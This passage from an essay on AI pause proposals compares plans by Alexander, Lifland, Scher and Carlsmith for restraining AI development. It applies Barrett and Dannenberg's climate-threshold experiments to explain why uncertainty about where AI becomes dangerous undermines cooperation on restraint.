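Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people need a plan in case a global pause fails. But he thinks reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out would probably help even then, while extreme forms could do harm. He puts the burden of proof on those who keep building something they believe might kill everyone. Both men support a mutual pause, so they disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest.

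In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) rejects stopping now, partly because of timing. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years at least, and thinks leading companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions. If they paused, trailing companies would catch up and competition would push everyone towards greater risks. Mechanize, which was hiring software engineers, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. Three years is short by the standards of this debate, but long enough for him to reach the same conclusion as the director about a pause today.

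Lifland and his colleagues would have the United States stop first and then negotiate, partly to show China that the United States is serious. One of the deals they have in mind, Plan S, is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Their fallback if China races anyway, Plan B, includes efforts to slow China down.

### Building the brakes

Each of these plans is easier to carry out if the means to stop already exist. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) distinguishes having these means, which it calls "building the brakes", from using them. Carlsmith's case for restraint starts with the time that safety work takes. If developers will reach the next level of capability before they know how to handle it, slowing down helps, even if AI does most of the safety research, because the AI needs time too. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but the views in the paper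 are his own.

Sceptics can more easily accept preparing the means to slow down, which is all the July employee statement asked for, than slowing down itself. Governments could register large clusters and train inspectors but impose no limits until evidence of danger appeared. If the director were right about when advanced AI will arrive, the inspectors would have little to do for many years. Her objection would then be about who decides when to impose limits. Krishnan's reaction to the superintelligence statement suggests that some sceptics would expect the limits to come early and cover too much.

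Carlsmith thinks limits on research would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips, which come from a specialised supply chain. As methods improve, any computing power that evades the limits becomes more useful. He also expects trouble when countries want to move from a complete halt to approving new systems one at a time, because they might have to share algorithms and trade secrets with their rivals to judge whether a system was safe. A simple halt avoids this, but if it isn't fully effective worldwide, the question of how to proceed safely will soon return.

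He is more worried about how restraint could go wrong than most people who favour it. An international regime might concentrate power in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly timed halt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer, or let unused progress build up and then reach society all at once. The backlash seems most likely if the sceptics are right that advanced AI is far away. After ten quiet years, people would notice the halt's drawbacks every day but would have seen no disaster to weigh against them.

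The plans differ most in what they expect from those who carry on:

| Plan | What it assumes about those who carry on | How a sceptical researcher could upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's late pause | They won't stop, but careful companies can stay ahead of them | Publish a method that removes the lead |
| Irving's limited pause | Some may stop when they see a rival stop | Count as one of the rivals and refuse |
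| Lifland's pause and negotiation | China may accept a deal, and others can slow it down if it doesn't | Help China catch up during the talks by publishing |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | They need many chips or rare skills, so inspectors can find them | Find a route that needs few chips |
| Carlsmith's brakes | Governments can count their chips more easily than control their ideas | Make uncounted chips more powerful |

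Publishing appears in several rows because someone who is racing can use ideas published by someone who isn't. None of the plans requires the director to believe that advanced AI is near, but most require her to withhold some results, as Szilard asked the physicists to do.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

An agreement has to hold even when its members disagree about how much restraint is enough. In their 2012 paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a similar problem with a laboratory game played for money. Ten players could each contribute up to 20 chips to prevent a disaster. Ten of a player's chips were worth €0.10 each, and the other ten were worth €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

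When players knew the threshold, they had a good reason to cooperate. If each contributed 15 chips, the group would reach the threshold of 150 exactly. A player who then held back one expensive chip would save €0.95 but lose €15, because the group would fall short. Most groups avoided the disaster. They also cooperated well when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could range from €10 to €20.

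Cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain, anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each additional chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the player who contributed it. With the €0.05 return, the player got back €0.20 for a chip that cost €1. The chip was worth €2 to all ten players together, so they would have done best to contribute everything, but they contributed far too little. Players could propose a group target and pledge an amount before contributing, but the pledges weren't binding.

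The point at which AI becomes dangerous is at least as uncertain, since nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. A company can sincerely say that the industry should slow down, as many did in 2026, and still doubt that its own next model will reach that point. If so, better public statements won't be enough to make companies hold back.

Disagreement can be worse than shared uncertainty. Suppose five sceptical players are sure that the threshold is 100 chips, and five worried players are sure that it is 150. The worried players can contribute at most 100 chips between them. If they do, the sceptics will think the group is already safe and contribute nothing, leaving the total below what the worried players think is needed to prevent disaster. The worried players can foresee this, so they have no reason to contribute either. Similarly, the director might think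 that six groups' restraint has already removed any danger, while the six think their sacrifice is pointless unless she joins them.

These experiments are compatible with the May 2026 model of a moratorium between two states, even though moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible made a pause more attractive in that model. There, a state that is less sure of winning gains less by racing, so it is less tempted to break a pause. A player in the climate game who is less sure where disaster begins gains less by holding back, because one person's restraint will probably not decide the outcome. The same developer may doubt both that racing will bring a prize and that stopping will prevent a disaster.

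An agreement would therefore be most likely to hold if people were unsure about the prize but knew where the danger begins. A long timeline provides only the doubt about the prize. The draft treaty tries to make up for the unknown danger threshold by setting a known limit of 10^24 FLOP. However, a training run slightly above that limit probably won't cause a catastrophe, so inspections and sanctions would have to replace the automatic €15 loss as the reason to respect it.

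Better evidence could also help. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changed sharply once the range of possible thresholds became narrow enough. With the payoffs above, a player gains by contributing an expensive chip only if the range is narrowed from 100 chips to less than about 16. Students playing for a few euros are a poor guide to the exact figure for companies or states, which can watch each other for years and punish cheating. But the arithmetic suggests that evaluators would have to narrow the range of dangerous capabilities substantially before developers restrained themselves without enforcement, and that a modest improvement in forecasting might have no effect.
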